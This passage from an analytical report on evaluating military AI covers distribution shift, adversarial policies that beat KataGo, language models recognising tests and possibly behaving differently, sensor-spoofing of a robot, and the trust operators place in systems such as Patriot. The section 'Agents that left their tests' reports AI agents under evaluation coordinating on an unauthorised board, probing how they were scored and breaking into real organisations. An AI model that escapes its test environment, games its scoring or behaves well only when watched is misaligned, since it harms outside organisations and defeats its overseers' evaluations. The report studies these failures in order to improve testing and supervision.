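It also assumes that people and machines vary in similar ways. When two human staffs disagree, a commander can question both about their reasons and assumptions. However, fewer than half of the human plans in the third DASH experiment were usable. Even allowing for the unfamiliar problems and the pressure, that result is a reason not to compare machines with an ideal staff.

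Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same scenarios as the models, which would supply the missing comparison. For planning, the Air Force could give 20 problems to five human staffs and run an agent five times on each problem, which would produce 100 human plans and 100 agent plans. It would need different staffs because people asked to solve the same problem again remember their earlier answers. Officers who didn't know which plans came from the agent would grade all of them, and the Air Force would also test the plans in simulation.

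## Does behaviour in tests carry over to combat?

An agent could do well in an experiment like that and still fail in war. Combat may put it in conditions that its developers never recorded or simulated. The enemy will also search for its weaknesses, which a panel of graders does not do. Conventional weapons share both problems, usually in a milder form. But unlike a missile, an agent may also be able to tell an exercise from a real operation and act differently in each.

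### When the setting changes

A learned model does well on new examples only if the clues it picked up in training still work there. When they don't, the model can fail on most of the new examples, as the copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs.

Testers can allow for a change in how often known conditions occur. A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time in clear air and 80 percent in haze will average 87 percent on a coast where haze covers 60 percent of pictures, and a commander can plan for that. But if the enemy burns oil to hide its vehicles, and no test picture showed that kind of smoke, testers have no accuracy figure for those conditions and can't calculate the average.

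Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the Pentagon's usual scale for new technology does not capture the risk that an AI model will fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operations. A model could still fail this way at level 7, which means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Mechanical systems, by contrast, typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, they say.

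They offer examples rather than measurements, such as a vision system trained in the desert and sent to the jungle, and they contrast these systems too sharply with older weapons. The Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder also failed when it was used in new waters. However, an engineer in 1940 could have predicted that problem by looking up the earth's magnetic field in the South Pacific, whereas nobody has comparable data on how oil smoke affects a classifier.

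A system that learns by trial and error in simulation develops a policy, a rule for choosing its next action, that favours whatever works best in the simulator. Some actions work best there only because the simulator is wrong about them. Suppose ten manoeuvres are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges the success rate of each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The manoeuvre that looks best will on average look about 6 points better than it is. With a thousand manoeuvres, the gap grows to about 13 points. A missile's simulator has errors too, but the missile does not learn by searching for the actions that score best in it.

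The two main remedies are to vary the simulated wind, friction and sensor delays at random, so that the policy can't depend on any one version of them, and to correct the simulator with data from the real machine. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone in simulation and used about 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator's errors. The drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

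That result shows that engineers can nearly close the gap for a narrow task on a course where they can fly beforehand. But the success depended on the surroundings looking the same to the drone's vision system as they had in training. An air force can seldom rehearse over enemy territory with the enemy's jammers switched on.

### An opponent who looks for the worst case

In war, conditions also change because an enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. The clearest evidence of how this can affect a learned planner comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. It plays better when it searches more steps.

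In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit the copy rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position to find out what KataGo would do, but could not inspect the network's inner workings. The researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the second program improved.

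The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early by passing. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Training the attacker took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing too soon, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. The attacker was not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 percent for most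 of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so an owner relying on that rating would have had no warning.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. The first new defence was nine rounds of training in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The second was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks.

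| Defence | Search steps per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped somewhat. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. But every defended version lost too often to a new attacker to count as safe, and one attacker found a new trick that did not involve rings. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games took less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo has this weakness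 because it trains against itself and so seldom meets an opponent that plays differently. Military planning software that trains mostly against copies of itself could have the same problem.

An average score couldn't have revealed this. Suppose a system can meet n kinds of situation, which occur in testing with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and it succeeds in them at rates s₁ to sₙ. Then

average score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

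An opponent who can choose the situation will choose the one where the system performs worst, however unlikely that situation would otherwise be. If the system fails in only one of 10,000 equally likely situations, its average score is 99.99 percent, and testers who pick situations at random would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of finding the failure. An opponent who can create that situation wins every time. He also finds it faster than random testers would, because each game shows him whether he is getting closer.

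Conventional weapons also meet enemies who adapt. A heat-seeking missile may chase a flare, and a radar-guided one may lose its target when the enemy jams its radar. But designers know that a heat seeker follows heat, so they can usually guess the countermeasure before the enemy uses it. KataGo, by contrast, had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had studied it closely. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

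An enemy would have a harder time than these researchers, who could play a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Unless the weapon's makers had built it on a public model, the enemy would first have to capture or steal its software. The ring attacker won only 6 and 4 percent of games against two other Go programs that it had never trained against. Secrecy may help, but one of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the trick from game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose Go because they expected a program so much stronger than its opponents to be hard to exploit.

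Enemies can also attack the information that a system relies on. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that reached its goal in all eight ordinary runs. When an attacker fed it misleading sensor readings or commands, it failed in 30 of 40 runs. With defensive software switched on, it reached its goal in only 11 of 90 further runs against the attacks that had worked. A tester who saw only the eight ordinary runs would have seen no failures, but eight successes support a claim of just 69 percent reliability, even without an enemy. If an agent plans from reports and messages, an enemy who plants a false report may change the plan without touching the software. Human staffs can be deceived too, but every copy of an agent may fall for the same report.

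### Systems that can recognise a test

A language model can detect from its input that it is being tested, even though nobody programmed it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A missile, by contrast, flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Some earlier machines did detect tests, but only because engineers designed them to. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that cut emissions when it detected an official test.

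It distorts a test only if the model also changes what it does. Suppose an agent would misbehave in a share f of situations that it took to be real. It recognises a share d of tests, and in a share b of those it behaves well because it has recognised them. The failure rate that testers see is then

f × (1 − b × d)

If the true failure rate f is 10 percent and the agent recognises 80 percent of tests (d), testers will see a failure rate of only 2 percent when the agent always acts on that recognition. If it acts on it one time in ten, they will see 9.2 percent, which is close to the true rate. Testers therefore can't work out from d alone how far to distrust their results.

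Researchers know most about d. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell which of 746 records of AI at work came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study using similar methods found scores of up to 83 percent overall and 95 percent on tasks where the AI used tools, as a military agent would.

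These models were answering a direct question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that their answers don't show whether a model notices a test while it is working on the task. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit, and they assume the models answered honestly.

Models seldom mention a test unprompted when they do ordinary tasks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 outputs from each of six open models and used another model to look for signs that they knew they were being tested. At most 6.1 percent of any model's outputs showed even a weak sign, and at most 0.2 percent showed a clear one. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.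 Artificial scenarios produce much higher rates. Li and colleagues cite tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in those tests.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari and colleagues also measured activity inside the six models and found a pattern in each that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. The strength of that pattern hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The pattern may partly reflect style, because test questions are also written differently from ordinary messages. Still, testers who read only what an agent writes could miss some of what it has recognised.

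The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. That link could arise even if recognising a test doesn't change behaviour, since the most obviously harmful requests may be both the easiest to refuse and the easiest to recognise as tests. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) avoided this problem by altering the models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Some models may comply more readily with a harmful request when they recognise it as a test, because nobody will get hurt.

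*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two other results that make a simple explanation less plausible. One group found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. This uncertainty has stopped at least one assessment. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was safe, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

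None of these experiments involved a military system, and the problem probably doesn't affect all military systems. An image classifier has no concept of a test, and no one has shown that a program that only flies an aircraft has one. An agent that reads orders and intelligence reports has far more clues that it is in an exercise, because exercises often use invented countries, tidy data and safety messages that never appear in war. If it behaves more cautiously in exercises than in combat, its test record will make it look safer than it is. It could also take more risks in exercises because it can tell that the casualties aren't real, and the army may then reject a system that would have worked.

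### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents being tested attacked targets outside the test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out while being tested on their hacking skills.

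METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI's testers had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

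Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April.

These agents were not weapons, and the evaluations asked them to hack, so it is not surprising that they were willing to attack something. Any claim that military agents would do the same is an inference. Richard and colleagues treat the two disclosures as symptoms of a wider problem, that testers of advanced AI still work largely ad hoc, without agreed standards. The incidents show four things that a military tester could get wrong.

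A test may contain fewer trials than it appears to. If 1,200 agents all behave well in independent runs, testers can claim about 99.8 percent reliability. If the agents coordinate, their runs may count as only one trial. Testers therefore have to check that the runs are independent, even if they designed them to be.

Testers also need to check that the test environment is contained. Engineers can set a safety zone around a missile range because they know how far a missile can fly. How far an agent's actions can spread depends on the systems it can reach and the plans it generates. If a team tests a command agent on a network with a forgotten link to a live system, the agent might send real orders.

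Scoring is another weak point. The boat-racing program found its loophole by trial and error, whereas these agents seem to have deliberately tried to learn how the scoring worked. Testers can keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach and examine their actions as well as their scores.

OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended. Testers need records that the agents cannot alter, and someone has to read them during the test.

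### Better exercises and independent attackers

Testers who want to extend existing methods can answer that testing is still worthwhile despite these problems. The Bureau of Ordnance learned from the Mark 14 torpedo to test in conditions like those of battle, and armies can do the same with AI.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found, however, that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. If that holds for military agents, adding detailed maps and radio chatter to an exercise would do little to stop an agent from recognising it as a test if no commander would set the task.

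Testers can get plausible tasks by using real ones. During actual operations, an army could give an agent the same orders and reports as its staff and compare the agent's plans with the staff's, without carrying out the agent's. The agent would have few clues that it was being tested, because only the lack of consequences would be artificial. But since nobody would act on its plans, the test couldn't show how the agent would respond to their results, or how an enemy would respond to the agent.

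Developers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites researchers who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Armies that buy commercial models may not have the access this requires. Heavy adjustment can also damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, one model returned empty answers at some settings.

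The work on KataGo is a strong argument for independent red teams, testers whose job is to make a system fail. In one project, outsiders used a learning program to find failures that years of ordinary play had not revealed. Browne and Bailey want such teams to check, for example, whether an armed drone ever ignores a no-strike zone or a ceasefire, though they accept that this can't catch every failure.

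A red team that finds no flaws can report how hard it searched, though flaws may remain. Tseng and colleagues measure a Go program's strength partly by how much computing power an attacker needs to beat it. A military red team might report that ten specialists with a captured copy of the software worked for three months and found no reliable way to make it attack the wrong target. This would be more useful to commanders than an average score, because they could compare the red team's effort with what the enemy is capable of. The result would no longer apply if the enemy put in more effort than the red team had, or if the software changed.

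### What Ukraine shows

Combat supplies the enemy and the setting that a test range lacks, which is part of the case for learning from use. The war in Ukraine, which has tested guided weapons against a capable opponent for years, shows how quickly a good record can go out of date. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The shell neither learns nor plans, so the problem exists even without those abilities.

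The war in Ukraine also provides evidence in favour of AI. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate against targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch no longer needs that link. Such software can evidently work outside the laboratory, against an enemy trying to stop it.

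That success is in steering towards a target, usually one that a person has already picked. It gives little evidence about whether a system could pick the right target, and none about an agent that plans a campaign or might recognise that it is in an exercise.

The figures also depend on which results the crews could see. A one-way drone destroys itself and any recording on board, so its crew relies on the video link, which fails most often where the jamming is worst. Suppose 100 drones attack. Sixty keep their video link, and 48 of those hit their targets. Of the 40 that lose the link, only 12 hit. Crews that count only the attacks whose results they saw will report a hit rate of 80 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent.

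Even an accurate count would describe only particular drones on a front where both sides constantly change their equipment. A navy preparing for a war in the Pacific could learn from that front how fast an enemy adapts, but it would need its own evidence of how often its drones would hit.

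## Do soldiers and commanders trust these systems to the right degree?

A navy with good evidence about its drones could still misuse them, because knowing a system's success rate doesn't ensure that officers rely on it when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance in the task at hand justifies. An officer who approves a wrong target because the software proposed it relies on it too much, while one who ignores a correct warning relies on it too little.

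A simple formula shows what each error costs. Let s be the share of the system's outputs that are right, a the share of those right outputs that the operator accepts, and c the share of wrong outputs that he catches and corrects. Then

team success = s × a + (1 − s) × c

For a system that is right 95 percent of the time, this gives:

| What the operator does | Team success |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95% |
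| Accepts 99% of the right outputs and corrects half of the wrong ones | 97% |
| Accepts 90% of the right outputs and corrects half of the wrong ones | 88% |

The last operator corrects as many errors as the second, but the force would do better without him. An operator who corrects half of this system's errors does more harm than good if he also rejects more than 2.6 percent of its correct outputs. If the system improves to 99 percent accuracy, that limit falls to 0.5 percent.

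### The Patriot in 2003

Armed forces encountered both errors long before they had AI agents. The US military has used highly automated weapons for decades, and a CNAS study of one of them, the Patriot, notes that the experience has not always been positive. The Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them by fixed rules and guides missiles to intercept them. It does not learn or plan in the sense used here. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

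The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. Late on 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer because its transponder had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

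The crew could see little to suggest that the symbol on the screen was wrong. The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft descending to its base could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

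*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command investigated and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Stricter discipline would therefore not have saved the Tornado, since the crew relied on the system about as much as the army had taught them to.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating procedure largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of this war, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The system succeeded against eight of the missiles and probably against the ninth.

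The Patriots' two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of their eleven engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Measured against the 41,000 sorties flown, the same two mistakes are an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements. A crew can't calibrate its trust from an error rate alone, because it also needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the sky for each enemy target.

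The operators had also lost some of the skills they needed to overrule the computer. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. More control would help little without the other changes, because an operator with one minute and no view of the airspace has hardly any basis for overruling the computer.

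### The system that saves F-16s

Pilots more readily accepted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has almost run out of time to pull up, the system rolls the wings level, climbs hard and hands back control. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the resulting dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

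For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early years in service. The pilots' views were mostly favourable. They trusted the system more when they heard that it had saved aircraft, and less when it intervened needlessly or they feared it would.

The system has one narrow job, and nobody disputes what success means. It intervenes rarely, and a conscious pilot sees at once what it did and whether the ground was really there. Its narrow job and rare interventions can't be the whole explanation, because the Patriot's main job was also narrow and its batteries fired at only eleven targets in a month. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A needless pull-up spoils a manoeuvre but teaches the pilot something about the system's false alarms, while a needless Patriot launch can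 kill two people, so Patriot crews had few minor errors to learn from.

A planning system could share these features if a force used it for a small enough task. Staff officers might write the plan themselves and use software only to flag units that will run out of fuel. They could check each warning in a minute, and a false one would do little harm. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favours restricted uses because, he says, operators in narrow cases still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, so they can check the machine's work.

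An agent that writes the whole plan is much harder to learn about this way, because it influences every decision and its recurring mistakes may show only in a defeat.

### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers recorded whether participants changed their answers.

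Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to accept too much of it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore turn distrust into overconfidence. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

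Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at two war colleges in October 2023 and described the survey in an article for the Modern War Institute. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war with a near-peer adversary and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the system, including its purpose, its supervision and how often it misidentified targets.

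The officers trusted systems more when they were precise, did not kill, and worked under human supervision. They also preferred systems that spared civilians, protected their own troops and followed international law. One officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95 percent accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 officer cadets that November. The cadets were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission.

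These preferences are mostly sensible, but they don't show whether the officers' trust is calibrated. The systems were imaginary, so there was no actual performance to compare with the officers' reliance on them. In each scenario, the officers also read an accuracy figure that a real commander may not have.

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, came closer to real use. They work at an Army laboratory that is developing ways to measure calibrated trust for the Pentagon, and they collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

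| Event | Soldiers |
|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 |
| Demonstration of four small drones | 10 |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 |
| Mock combat between units | 18 |
| Platoon exercises with networked sensors, weapons and planning tools | 23 |
| Live-fire trials of an armed drone (18) and an armed four-legged robot (6) | 24 |

For the live trials, the researchers divided the drone users into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees. This is a good way to see whether trust depends on performance, but the exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

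The questionnaire was also a problem. One question asked whether soldiers preferred the AI to a "battle buddy". The researchers found four factors underlying the answers, one of which consisted of positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction, so they concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly. They also recorded how much soldiers relied on the equipment in the virtual battlefield. This measure may prove more useful, but they were still analysing the data in 2025.

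None of the three projects reports testing a system that learns in service. Horowitz and Kahn's participants judged single pictures, and Lushenko's officers judged descriptions. The Army study included an AI mission-planning tool in the event with 23 soldiers, but Mezzacappa and colleagues give no results for it and don't say how long its plans were. The studies therefore provide the least evidence about trust in agents that learn and plan, which are the hardest to test.

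### Why supervision gets harder

To supervise a system well, a person needs to understand roughly what it is doing, what it will do next and where it performs badly, and needs the time and authority to step in. Richard and colleagues base this on research on human operators, and they think agents make each of these requirements harder to meet.

An operator's understanding of a system goes out of date as the system changes. US Army Cyber Command is trying to keep up with its AI agents through daily checks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), staff review the agents' work every day, retrain those that need it, and gradually decide which tasks each can do alone. For now, a human stays in the loop for all of the work. Daily checks can keep the staff's knowledge current, but each retraining makes some of that knowledge wrong, and staff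 don't learn from the retraining which part. They will also have less of the work to check as the agents are given more freedom, as planned.

Common sense about which tasks are difficult doesn't help much either. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* cites METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who had watched it complete the robotics task would naturally have trusted it with the ten-second one.

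Operators also can't treat unexpected behaviour as a reliable sign of a fault, as they usually can with ordinary software. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, known as collaborative combat aircraft, describes the first live flight of one of these aircraft with its new autonomy software. The agent had to choose which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. In combat, an equally odd turn might distract an enemy and save a pilot's life.

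If an agent surprises its operator 20 times, with 15 good moves and five faults, an operator who overrides every surprise prevents the five faults but also blocks the 15 good moves. That makes sense if a fault means a collision, but not if it only means a slightly longer route.

Operators also have less time to intervene. The Patriot crew had a minute, while the planned rate of targeting decisions with Maven would allow 3.6 seconds for each. In the studies that Richard and colleagues review, available time is one of the best predictors of how well people take over from a remote machine, and it often matters more than experience. Training can therefore make up for only part of the lost time. The studies also show that more automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves operators less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails. A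 test made up of routine missions will favour the more automated design without revealing its main drawback.

Officers tend to approve a plan that is fluently written. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reallocates tasks whenever a unit's status changes. Officers would then have the least time for each decision when the fighting is heaviest. They will approve more often as the agent becomes more reliable, but also as approving becomes a habit, and no one can tell which has happened from the approval rate alone. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time and officers approve 98 percent of its recommendations, at least three in every hundred recommendations are both wrong and approved. Richard and colleagues want forces to count rejections and record the reasons.

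### Testing the supervisor

Helmer complained that testers seldom check whether people correct a machine's errors, and added that testers often ignore the reverse case, in which a person overrules a machine that was right. In the formula's terms, programmes measure s, assume that c is high, and leave out a. Helmer and colleagues also note in their summary that operators consistently surprise designers by how they use equipment, or fail to use it, even when it contains no AI.

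Measuring c takes many hours. To claim with 95 percent confidence that an officer catches at least 90 percent of an agent's errors, testers need to see him catch 29 in a row. If the agent errs in 1 percent of its recommendations, he will have to review about 2,900 recommendations, which takes 48 hours at a minute each. Planting extra errors would shorten the test but probably overstate c, because an officer who sees an error every ten minutes is likely to stay more alert than one who sees an error every 100 minutes. A fairer test would hide a few errors in long shifts of ordinary work, but it would take much more of officers' time.

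The result would also apply only to the agent as tested because, as Richard and colleagues point out, people can calibrate their reliance on an agent only if they know how well it performs.

### Do explanations help?

If an operator can't predict what an agent will do, the obvious remedy is to have it explain its actions. Richard and colleagues find some support for this. Displays that show what a system is doing and why tend to improve operators' awareness, their performance and how accurately they use automation. In some tasks, showing the system's uncertainty also helps people rely on it more appropriately.

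The benefits are inconsistent, however. Some displays add to the mental load, and explanations can increase over-reliance when they are hard to follow or merely make an answer sound plausible. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the formula, such an explanation raises a and lowers c.

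Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

This suggests that explanations should help an army most when they rest on facts somebody can look up. Suppose an agent recommends sending a convoy over the northern bridge at dawn. One reason it gives is that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the heaviest truck weighs 35, which an officer can check in a minute. Another is that the enemy expects a night crossing. That reason may be more important and sounds just as convincing, but the officer has no quick way to check it. Explanations therefore offer less protection against poor judgement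 about the enemy. A stated reason also may not be the one that produced the recommendation.

### The Air Force's effort to prepare airmen

The US Air Force is issuing guidance and planning training on AI without waiting for better evidence. It published a doctrine note on AI in April 2025, according to JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025). Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the service was finishing a course to teach all personnel the basics of AI, but had not announced a starting date. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, also plans to teach AI and data skills in every role and support certification programmes.

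The wingmen will be the first test of this preparation. The Air Force intends to have more than 150 of them ready for combat by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (2026), and expects one pilot to manage several. An experimental unit is already giving them to operators, and Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals. The test pilot, who reviewed the drafts, says the Air Force still has no guidance that teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is clever or broken. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, likewise expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents.

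Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to trust between operators and these aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is more promising than a general course. A simulator can let pilots learn from mistakes that do little harm. F-16 pilots had that chance with their collision system, but Patriot crews did not. Simulation will help only if the simulated agent makes the same mistakes as the real one, and if pilots practise again after each major update.

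The test pilot proposes a single manual for supervising agents on different aircraft. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent rather than for a human, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. A pilot could then watch the agent closely during the tasks where it is weak and leave it alone during the rest. But the probabilities would have to come from tests, and an update to the agent could make them wrong.

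The Air Force could check whether any of this training works by giving trained and untrained airmen the same mixture of right and wrong advice from an agent. If the trained group accepts more of the right advice and catches more of the wrong, the training has helped them judge when to trust the agent. If they accept more of both, it has made them more comfortable with AI but no better at supervising it.
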